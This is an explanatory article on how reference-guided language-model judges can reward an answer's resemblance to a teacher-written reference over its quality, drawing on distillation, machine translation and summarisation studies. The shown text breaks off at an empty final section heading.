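# When reference-guided judges reward resemblance to the teacher instead of quality

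## How a judge uses a reference answer

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads a task and one or more answers and returns a verdict, usually a score or a choice of winner. Researchers use such judges to evaluate AI systems on open-ended work like explaining, advising or summarising, where no simple program can check the result and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither side called a tie, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

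Many judges also see a reference answer (or reference), a text that serves as the standard for scoring the others. These judges are reference-guided, while judges that see only the task and the answers are reference-free. References can make judges more accurate. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), one judge's agreement with human annotators fell from 92.22% to 80.83% without them. But a reference also reflects its author's habits of content and style, and a judge may score answers higher for sharing those habits even when they are no better.

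### What the prompt contains

Apart from its training, a judge has only its prompt to go on. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on mathematics written by people, draws the usual distinction between two formats. In pointwise scoring the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark. In pairwise comparison it sees two answers and picks the better one. Here is an invented pointwise prompt for a reference-free judge:

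> Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for how well it serves the person who asked. Reply with the number only.
>
> Question: Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?
>
> Answer: Cold speeds up the change that makes starch go hard, so the crumb firms up sooner.

To make the judge reference-guided, a developer adds a few lines:

> Reference answer: Starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing point, and this firms the crumb. A freezer almost stops the process, so freeze any bread you want to keep.
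>
> Compare the answer with the reference before you rate it.

Either version becomes a pairwise comparison if the developer adds a second answer and changes the opening instruction to "Say which answer is better, A or B, or declare a tie."

When the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge can check a response against the stated reason bread goes stale instead of having to supply that reason itself. This gives it some protection against a confident wrong answer. But the reference also contains a tip about freezers that the question didn't ask for, and the judge may take a point off an answer that leaves the tip out.

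The reference-free prompts that Zheng and colleagues published tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Their reference-guided prompts list only correctness and helpfulness, and instruct the judge to begin by comparing the answer with the reference. This makes sense for mathematics, the example they give, but anyone who compares scores from the two sets of prompts is changing the criteria as well as adding the reference.

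A reference-free pointwise judge computes a score J(q, a) from a question q and an answer a. A reference-guided judge computes J(q, r, a), where r is the reference. Changing r can therefore change the score even if the answer stays the same.

Comparing n systems pairwise takes n(n−1)/2 pairings per question, or 190 for 20 systems. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times. Pointwise scoring needs only one rating per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

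### Answer keys, baseline opponents and exemplars

Researchers use the word "reference" for at least three different things.

An answer key states the one correct result. Its wording should not matter, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer is equivalent to it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) limits the judge to answers that a program can't settle. For mathematics, a program compares each answer with the key symbolically, and the judge is used only when the key is a description in words that no program can match. For search questions, the judge looks only at answers that failed an exact match, so that it can accept correct ones that are phrased differently.

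A baseline opponent is a model whose answers a system tries to beat. In AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, the judge compares each system's answer with the answer of one fixed model, and the system's score is its win rate. Arena-Hard works in much the same way. Using a fixed opponent saves money because 20 systems need 20 pairings per question instead of 190. The terms can be confusing, since *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), a study of attacks on judges, calls the opponent's answer a "reference response". But a system cannot win by resembling its opponent. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two identical answers, the judges always declared a tie, so a perfect copy of the opponent's answer earns a draw, while a perfect copy of a reference should earn top marks.

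An exemplar is one good answer among many possible ones. Most open-ended questions allow only this kind of reference, and developers disagree about how the judge should use it. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) includes a prompt with the warning that the reference may not be the only possible answer and merely illustrates a high-level response. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), a test on mobile-network engineering, instructs the judges to rely mainly on their own knowledge of the field and to treat the reference "only as a semantic guide".

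Other designs tie the judge much more closely to the reference. The judge in *Harness Annealing* (2026) awards up to 20 points on each of five criteria. Two of these are correctness, defined as agreement with the reference, and completeness, defined as coverage of its key points, so 40 of the 100 points depend directly on the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that earlier prompts supplied a reference with little guidance on how to use it. Its core prompt for pairwise comparison goes further than *Harness Annealing* by making the judge's goal to determine which output "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference".

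*PsychiatryBench* (2025), by Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, also uses similarity as its official measure. The benchmark has 5,188 questions in eleven types of task. Its reference answers come from published psychiatry textbooks and casebooks, so human experts wrote them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions for 56 cases that had none in the books. On the open-ended tasks the judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gives each answer a similarity score from 0 to 100, and a system's final score is the average. On diagnosis questions, a 50 means that the answer has some relevant diagnoses but lacks major elements, and a 100 means a perfect match in core meaning. The judge's instructions are to ignore writing style and not to penalise extra material that is accurate and relevant.

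These precautions are sensible, but different judges can still score similarity on different scales. When Fouda and colleagues tested three judges on the same diagnosis tasks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 74 with Llama as the judge, 61 with Google's LearnLM and 53 with GPT-4o mini. Llama was also one of the systems under test, a circularity they acknowledge.

One of their published samples shows how judging can go wrong even with an expert reference. A 12-year-old boy washes his hands compulsively, has an occasional facial tic and had a streptococcal throat infection two months ago. The question asks for the differential diagnosis, meaning the conditions that might explain these symptoms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 put PANDAS first, a childhood disorder in which a streptococcal infection sets off such symptoms, and listed four alternatives. The judge gave this answer 30, using as its reference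 a textbook passage that surveys medical illnesses that can cause anxiety, from thyroid disease to vitamin B12 deficiency, and mentions PANDAS only once, in passing.

A score of 30 is defensible as a measure of overlap with the reference answer, but it looks far too low as a measure of how useful the answer would be to a doctor seeing this boy. The sample can't be typical, since the same model averaged 89.9 on the whole diagnosis task.

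### Who writes the references

Experts are the most authoritative source of references, but also the scarcest. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, cost less, but their work varies more in quality. A common compromise in translation is post-editing, where a person corrects a machine's draft. This is faster than writing from scratch but leaves much of the machine's phrasing in place.

Often a strong model writes the reference by itself. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of cheaper substitutes for language-model judges, has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solve the user's request carefully, then shows the reference-guided judge a reference described as "a trusted solution". The judge can also write its own reference. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could solve some mathematics problems when asked separately but misjudged other people's solutions to them, because the wrong answers in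 the prompt misled it. So they had GPT-4 solve each problem alone, then showed it its own solution as the reference.

Researchers use model-written references to cut costs and to cover subjects that lack human-written ones. In *AI University*, Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) set out to build a teaching assistant for a graduate course on the finite element method, a numerical technique for solving engineering equations. A similar project in computer science had eight semesters of real questions and answers to draw on. This course had no such archive, so they had GPT-4o write 4,648 question-and-answer pairs from the textbook, lecture transcripts and coding assignments. At ten minutes a pair, a person would have needed about 775 hours to write them. Experts reviewed 200 of the pairs and rated their technical quality 2.64 out of 3 on average.

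### Teachers and students

Shojaei and colleagues trained a model on most of these pairs and held back 465, a tenth of them, as references for testing it.

A student is a model that learns from the outputs of another model or a human annotator, called its teacher. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trains on example answers, and each training step adjusts its parameters to make it more likely to produce the example, word by word. If a teacher model wrote the examples, SFT is a form of distillation, which transfers one model's abilities to another, usually smaller, model. Because the student learns to reproduce the whole text, it can pick up the teacher's usual length, order of points and frequent phrases along with its facts.

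Preference optimisation trains a model on judgments instead of examples to copy. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, without first training a separate model to predict the labels. A teacher can still write the answers or choose between them.

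*AI University* used SFT to train a student, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, with GPT-4o as the teacher. GPT-4o also wrote the references and judged the student against the original Llama model under two prompts. One prompt covered matching words, similar structure and consistent examples, while the other covered accuracy, concepts and completeness. Separately, four people with advanced knowledge of the subject compared the two models' answers to 100 questions from real students, without knowing which model had written which.

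| Who compared the answers | Student better | Original better | Both equal | Neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, on wording and structure | 43.4% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, on accuracy and completeness | 43.2% | 26.9% | 9.0% | 20.9% |
| Four people, on correctness and usefulness | 47% | 25% | 16% | 12% |

Shojaei and colleagues concede that GPT-4o's double role may have introduced some bias. As a check, they used cosine similarity, which turns two texts into lists of numbers and measures how nearly the lists point the same way. By that measure, the student came closer to the reference on 86% of the questions. This check replaces GPT-4o as the judge, but GPT-4o still supplied both the references and the answers that the student trained on.

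The human ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that the student had improved, by a margin close to the one in the table's second row. They are not decisive, because the four raters were authors of the paper and the questions were not the ones GPT-4o had judged. Some resemblance was also intended, since the assistant was meant to sound like the course. But the human ratings do not explain the first row, where the student leads by about five to one. GPT-4o wrote both the reference answers and the training data, so a student that had learned the subject from it would do well on that comparison, and so might one that had learned little more than how GPT-4o writes.

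## Why resemblance and quality are different things

Finding out whether a student has learned its subject or only its teacher's way of writing requires two separate measures. Quality is how well an answer serves the task, measured without the reference. Resemblance is how close the answer comes to the reference in content, wording, format or style. The case for worrying about such scores then has three premises and a conclusion:

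1. Many tasks have several good answers that differ from one another.
2. Of two equally good answers, the judge gives the higher score to the one closer to the reference.
3. Training methods differ in how closely their outputs resemble the work of whoever wrote the reference.
4. A ranking of training methods can therefore reflect imitation instead of quality.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. Whether it does happen in a particular evaluation depends on how large the effects are.

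### A model of the score

Suppose a judge's score S is the answer's quality Q plus a bonus for its resemblance R:

S = Q + wR

R runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a perfect copy), and the weight w is the number of points the judge adds for a perfect copy. The gap between two training methods is then

ΔS = ΔQ + wΔR

where Δ means the first method's average minus the second's.

In an invented example, student A copies the teacher that wrote the references, and its answers have a quality of 6.0 and a resemblance to the teacher's answers of 0.8. Student B learned in some other way, and its answers have a higher quality, 6.6, but a lower resemblance, 0.5.

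| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | B |
| 1 | 6.8 | 7.1 | B |
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Tie |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.1 | A |

B leads by 0.6 on quality and A leads by 0.3 on resemblance, so A scores higher overall once w, the weight on resemblance, exceeds 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. With w at 3, A scores higher even though B is the better student.

If two methods resemble the reference equally, the bonus cancels and the ranking is right, although both scores are too high. If they don't, a larger test set will average out the judge's random errors but won't change the difference in their bonuses, wΔR.

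In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied a related problem, comparing rules for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right. When exact match with reference answers supplied the labels, the chosen rules beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score, an error measure. When people labelled the same 141 answers, those rules did worse than the stated confidence by 0.103. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, and each rejection favoured whichever rule had less confidence in that answer. On new questions, the gap under human labels shrank to 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero.

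Scores alone are not enough to determine w. If A leads by 0.3, the judge may be unbiased and A better by 0.3, or A may be worse by 0.6 with w at 3. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem in measuring whether judges favour their own outputs. In its simplest form, the paper's regression predicts a judge's score as β times the human-rated quality, plus a fixed bonus γ if the judge wrote the answer. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so an answer of quality 0.5 scores 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. Replacing authorship with resemblance gives roughly the formula above. The paper's simulations also show why the human ratings are essential. Without them, the same bonus can go unnoticed when the judge's own answers are worse than the others, and looks too large when they are better.

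The formula is a simplification. The weight probably varies with the judge, the prompt and the subject, and Q and R often rise together.

### Whether good answers differ

The first premise fails when a task has a single right answer or when all its good answers look much alike. Researchers can test it by collecting answers that people rate as equally good and measuring how much they differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort short English requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. It classed 26,070 as allowing several valid answers and 8,817 as not. They also had 25 people compare each of many pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the raters often split over which was better.

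Even when a question calls for only one word, many answers can be equally valid. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models questions of this kind, and 95% of the replies to one question were "oak". Another tree would have been just as good an answer, but it would have differed from a reference written by almost any of those models.

### Whether judges reward resemblance

The cleanest test keeps the answer the same and changes the reference. The answer's quality stays the same, so any systematic change in the score comes from the reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Three people marked the answers. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then marked the same answers with no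 solution, with the official solution, and with a solution the researchers had deliberately corrupted, for example by flipping a sign.

The judges' average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when they were given no solution, 8.3% when given the correct one and 31.6% when given the false one. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, each judge's error was about 4% to 12% with no solution or the correct one, and between 29% and 60% with the false one.

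So references affect scores, but this is weaker evidence for the premise as stated, because the reference solutions were false and the prompt told judges to compare answers with them strictly. A closer test would swap one good reference for another that takes a different approach. If scores stayed the same, the premise would be false for that judge. The false solutions also distorted the judges' rankings less than their scores. The judges' rank correlation with people fell only from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with the false one. This is consistent with the formula, because a false solution is about equally unlike right and wrong answers, so ΔR stays small.

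*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports nearly the opposite behaviour. When its experiments replaced the correct name in a reference with a wrong one, judges tended to disregard the reference and rely on their prior knowledge. The difference may be because models have memorised many facts about people and places but not the results of particular textbook calculations. In that case, w would be smallest on questions whose answers the judge has memorised and largest on those it is least able to answer without the reference.

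### Whether training methods differ in resemblance

Supervised fine-tuning gives a clear reason to expect a difference. It adjusts the student to maximise

Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token (a word or part of one) and π is the probability the student gives it. As *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) points out, every token from the teacher receives the same credit. A stock opening phrase counts as much, token for token, as the number that answers the question.

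Other kinds of distillation can put even more weight on style. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores it token by token. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that this feedback was about 3.5 times stronger at style-related positions than at mathematical ones.

The effect also appears in finished models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) trained models on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output. The models' style moved closer to ChatGPT's, but their factual accuracy remained weak. Human raters still scored them well because the answers were fluent, confident and well structured, so a quick human rating isn't a safe measure of Q either. *The One-Word Census* compared models at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning moved their answers furthest towards those of other models.

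The argument fails if every method's answers resemble the reference equally closely, and there is some evidence that models are converging. Jiang and colleagues used a similarity score on which unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2, and different models' answers to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that on 30 of 50 prompts, even answers built on different ideas typically scored above 0.7, so much of the similarity may come from sharing a topic. Measuring how closely each method's answers resemble the reference on the test questions would show directly whether the methods differ.

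### The reply that resemblance is evidence of quality

One defence of reference-guided judging is that the bonus for resemblance is deserved, because an answer that resembles a good one is probably good. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives surprisingly good evidence for this. It used BLEU, a measure from machine translation, to choose between chatbot answers on about 900 prompts. BLEU counts short runs of words that an answer shares with one or more references and penalises answers that are too short. It cannot check whether an answer is true, yet with five references from strong models it picked the answer that people preferred 74.2% of the time. That was within four points of two models trained specifically to predict human preferences. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 65.1%.

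Language-model judges show a similar pattern. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, eleven judges agreed with human annotators 73.7% of the time without a reference. When prompted to pick whichever answer was closer to a reference written by GPT-4o, they agreed 77.7% of the time. When prompted to pick the answer that better followed the instruction, with the reference as an aid, they agreed 79.1% of the time. Judging resemblance alone therefore gave most of the improvement, and asking about quality added a little more.

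Training for resemblance can still help. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for a small Qwen model, and its average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. When a preference model supplied the reward instead, the average was 45.9. Human evaluators rated models trained with either reward about equally.

But these results depend on the reference. When a very small Qwen model wrote the reference, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent solutions can look quite different. And a match with the reference is stronger evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it's wrong. In a set of factual questions that Feng and colleagues examined, about 4% of the answers labeled correct based on the reference were wrong, but about 30% of those labeled incorrect were right.

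### Fidelity and accuracy in distillation

Distillation researchers had to distinguish copying from being right before language-model judges came into use. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) defined fidelity as how well a student matches its teacher's predictions, and generalisation as how well it performs on new data, measured most simply by accuracy. In their experiments, mainly on image classifiers, training a student on more images raised its fidelity but lowered its accuracy when student and teacher had the same design. With fewer images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which a perfect copy can't be, and closer copying removed that advantage. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy both rose, though accuracy only slightly.

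They also warn that agreement does not prove copying. Suppose three independently trained models are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of the questions, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. To check for copying, they use a control student, trained in the same way by a different teacher. If the control matches the original teacher as closely as the real student does, the agreement comes from the student and teacher both being right. The same control would help in measuring R.

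Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found little link between a student language model's fidelity to its teacher and its performance. They measured fidelity as the word overlap between the student's reasoning and the teacher's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between this overlap and the student's performance was 0.01. Agreement on final answers had no clear relation to performance on four of six mathematics tests and a negative one on the other two. Distillation still improved most of the students, so they gained from their teachers without reproducing the teachers' reasoning.

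Fidelity can even rise because a student's output has become worse. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students in on-policy distillation that start repeating themselves. The teacher predicts each next token from what the student has already written, so it begins to predict more repetition, and the two appear to agree. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured gap between teacher and student by a factor of 63.

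The reply therefore holds for a ranking if the better system is at least as close to the reference as the worse one, or if it is further away but w times the gap in resemblance is smaller than the gap in quality. One of these conditions is likely to hold when the reference is better than the answers being compared and the systems came close to it by being right. This is much less likely when one system was trained on the reference author's outputs, because even its weak answers will share the author's habits. The chatbots in the BLEU test were older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that wrote the references, so they could not have learned from it. We therefore can't tell from their results what would happen with a system that had.

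### Hard cases

An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, so matching the reference's final result is the same as being right, and rewarding the match does no harm. Differences in form, such as rounding, can still cause problems. One textbook question asks how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field, and the official answer is 9.4 yards. All five judges used by Yeadon and colleagues gave zero to the more exact 9.361 when they graded without the official answer. Supplying official solutions made such errors slightly more common, raising the number of fully correct answers that every judge marked zero from 9 to 12. But it also cut the number of wrong answers that every judge gave full marks from 13 to 2.

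The quality of an essay is hard to measure. Yeadon and colleagues had five experienced people mark 55 scripts of short physics essays, and the average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, close to chance. Giving the AI judges marking guidance and five sample scripts with their marks cut their average error from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, but their rank correlation with the human average stayed near zero. The judges learned from the samples where marks usually fall, but not how to tell a better essay from a worse one. A test of reference bias on essays like these would first need a more reliable measure of quality, perhaps a narrower one, such as whether the facts are right.

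An answer that improves on the reference becomes less like it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. More accurate models lost points wherever they were right and the key was wrong, so they scored below their true accuracy. Published solutions also contain mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to the benchmarks themselves. In many cases, the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong. This problem matters more as systems improve, as translation researchers learned when machines began to outdo human references.

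An answer that shares the reference's mistake gets credit for it. Shared mistakes are common even among models that did not learn from each other. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. A student can also learn mistakes from the outputs of the teacher that wrote the reference. Using the teacher's probabilities as a check may not help, since *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that, more than half the time on some tasks, teachers preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

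Some tasks require the teacher's style, such as when a company wants every reply in its house voice. Resemblance in style is then part of quality, and R should include only the resemblance that the task doesn't require. Copying whole sentences is still a failure. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had models write reviews in particular people's styles and counts near-verbatim reuse as copying rather than successful imitation. But an author's favourite expressions can be part of the style, and when the prompt discouraged reuse, most models repeated fewer phrases than human-written reviews normally share. A judge for this task would need more than a single similarity score, because it would have to reward favourite expressions while penalising lifted sentences.

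## Reference bias in translation and summarisation

Before language models were used as judges, translation researchers tested human raters for reference bias by swapping one good reference for another. Most sentences have many correct translations, and a few test sets include several professional translations of each sentence.

### The same translations against four references

Bilingual raters are hard to find, so researchers often showed English speakers a human translation and asked how much of its meaning the machine translation expressed. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested this shortcut in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*.

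The experiment used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each with four professional reference translations. Twenty native English speakers worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. Five more raters, who knew Chinese, saw the original sentence instead. All 25 scored the same 100 translations from 1 (none of the meaning) to 5 (all of it). Fomicheva and Specia picked sentences where the machine's wording was much closer to some references than to others. This makes a bias easier to detect, but probably also makes it look larger than it would on ordinary sentences.

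One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while those whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0.

Across all 100 sentences, raters who shared a reference agreed with each other slightly more than raters who didn't. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the averages were 0.197 and 0.163. Raters who worked from the Chinese averaged 0.190. The groups' average scores also differed:

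| Reference | Average human score (1 to 5) | BLEU against this reference (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 10.6 |

BLEU, as before, measures the words and short phrases that a translation shares with the reference.

Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters in favour of translations that make similar choices. The average scores are poor evidence that raters favoured similarity, because the group that used Reference 4 gave the highest scores even though the machine translations shared the least wording with it. Some other difference between the references or the raters must have contributed to the differences in scores.

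### A re-examination that found no bias

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) rechecked the data and code from the 2016 study and found errors in its confidence intervals. The code made the intervals too narrow and drew its random samples in a nonstandard way. After they fixed these errors, the intervals for raters with the same reference and raters with different references overlapped.

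They also had a simpler explanation for the differences between groups, which is that one or two harsh raters in a group of five could account for much of the gap. The four group averages spanned 0.76 points, while the individual raters' averages within one group spanned 0.97, even though everyone in it had the same reference.

Because the intervals overlapped, this experiment could neither establish the effect nor rule it out. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a new one that measured quality separately. Professional translators corrected each machine translation using the source but no reference. A corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine was wrong, so comparing the two leaves little room for reference bias. Crowdworkers then scored every translation from 0 to 100 against its corrected version and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference, with at least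 15 ratings per translation in each run. If raters mark down unfamiliar wording, some translations should score well against their corrected versions and badly against the reference.

The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for 100 Chinese-to-English translations and 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish ones. BLEU scores against the ordinary reference correlated with the scores from the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588, respectively.

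Two translations did not fit the pattern. In one case, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine translated "A straightforward man" with *sencillo* (simple, unpretentious), while the reference used *sincero* (sincere). Raters marked the machine translation down, although Ma and colleagues considered both translations correct. This was the only case of reference bias they found.

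The two papers agree that BLEU depends heavily on the choice of reference. They disagree about whether the reference also biases human raters. The later study is more convincing on this point because it has many more ratings per translation and a separate measure of quality. It rules out a large bias on the sentences it tested. A small one could remain, since the experiment compared individual translations and did not test whether a system with a distinctive style is marked down slightly on every sentence.

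### References that sound translated

Human translators tend to carry over the word order and phrasing of the source, and linguists call the result translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that scoring against such references favours systems that translate just as literally. They tested this on 22 English-to-German systems from the 2019 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition.

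Linguists were asked to paraphrase the reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. One headline is about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The standard German reference keeps that order, while one paraphrase puts the churches' problems before the bells.

With the paraphrases as references, the leading systems' BLEU scores fell from around 44 to around 15, but BLEU's ranking of the systems moved closer to the human ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the 2018 competition. Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the standard references, giving them 81.8 out of 100 for preserving the meaning of the source, against 85.3.

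The matching phrases suggest why the paraphrased references worked better. The winning system's most frequent four-token match with the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. Its most frequent matches with the paraphrases were phrases that carry content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

Freitag and colleagues then compared three systems that differ in how natural their German sounds. One learned only from existing pairs of English and German sentences. Another added automatic post-editing, in which a second model rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third added back-translation, which machine-translates ordinary German text into English and trains on the resulting pairs.

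| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The system that people rated lowest scored highest against the standard reference, the same kind of reversal as in the invented example of students A and B. The paraphrased references give the right order, but by margins of only 0.2 points.

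Such reversals also affect which systems developers build. A follow-up paper, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), compared two English-to-German systems developed from the same components. The researchers chose the first system's design by its BLEU score on standard references and the second's by its BLEU score on paraphrased references. On a new test with standard references, the first system scored 45.0 and the second 39.8, a gap that would normally lead a developer to discard the second. But professional linguists rated the second system's quality higher, at 4.72 on a six-point scale compared with 4.27 for the first. They also found the second more fluent in 63.8% of comparisons and the first in 27.2%.

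Combining the predictions of four models raised the BLEU score on the test set from 41.1 to 43.6 against standard references but lowered it from 13.6 to 13.3 against paraphrased references. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours average phrasing because it promotes wording on which all four agree.

### A second human translator

The question of whether references bias human raters came up again when machine translation systems began to score as well as human translators. In the 2019 competition, raters scored Facebook's German-to-English system and a human translation by comparing each with a reference, which was a second human translation. Neither scored significantly higher, which led to a claim that the system had reached human parity.

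Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, asked whether the human translator had lost points for differing from the reference. The machine's output scored 35.9 BLEU against the reference, while the two human translations scored 21.9 against each other.

To check, Toral had two professional translators and one non-translator with advanced German rank all three translations of 317 sentences. They saw the German source and ranked the former reference alongside the other two translations. Both professionals preferred the competing human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, and also preferred it to the former reference. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the tie.

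The reference may have produced the tie, but the third rater's choices point to another explanation. This rater, a non-translator, preferred the machine's version to the competing human one by 66% to 19% without a reference. The competition had used crowdworkers and researchers instead of professional translators, and their lack of expertise alone could have produced the tie. Toral changed the raters, the context they saw and the role of the reference at the same time. Separating these causes would require the same raters to score the same translations with and without the reference.

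### Summaries that people preferred

Summarisation researchers had a more basic problem because many of their references were poor summaries. They needed large datasets, so they built them from summary-like text that news sites already published. The CNN/DailyMail dataset uses the bullet points that accompany articles. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary and deletes it from the article, so the reference can contain facts missing from the remaining text.

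*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO had been trained on these references and had the best published results on both datasets. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including summarisation. GPT-3 worked from a one-line instruction and, as far as the researchers knew, had not been trained on the standard summarisation datasets. Three people chose the best summary of each of 200 new articles, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC. By majority vote, GPT-3 had the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO.

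ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap for summaries, gave the opposite result. On the standard test sets, GPT-3 scored nearly 7 points below BRIO on CNN articles and about 20 below on XSum. Researchers had generally trusted gaps of 5 points or more to reflect human preferences. The ROUGE scores and the human readers' choices cover different articles, because ROUGE needs references and Goyal and colleagues had none for the new ones. But the difference in articles probably can't explain such a strong conflict. The variation in readers' tastes is a better reason for caution, since all three readers agreed on GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles.

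T0's scores show how training on the references can raise ROUGE. T0 had been trained on three of the four datasets in the ROUGE comparison, and it beat GPT-3 on all three. GPT-3 scored slightly higher on the fourth, Newsroom. T0 may have learned something useful about summarising from those datasets, but readers preferred GPT-3's summaries in both the CNN and the BBC style. A student model whose teacher also wrote the references is in a similar position.

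Removing the reference did not solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues also tried seven metrics that compare a summary only with the article, and none matched the human ranking on both datasets. Some had been trained on reference summaries as examples of good work, so a scoring method can favour the style of the references even when it scores without them.

Better references do help. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), researchers hired freelance writers to produce new reference summaries, and raters who checked 100 of them found them much better than the originals. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites evidence that the original references averaged only 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.5 for summaries by language models, and that high-quality references bring metrics significantly closer to human preferences.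 Part of the problem was therefore the quality of these particular references, rather than the use of references in general. Because a freelance writer needs about 15 minutes per summary, the 2025 paper uses model-written references instead, which can introduce a bias of their own.

Language-model judges offered another way to reduce reference bias. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023), a prompted language model scored summaries by GPT-3, BRIO and T0, using a reference only when rating relevance. Its scores agreed with people's overall preferences and their ratings of each aspect of quality, while ROUGE again scored GPT-3 low.

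### When the reference is worse than the systems

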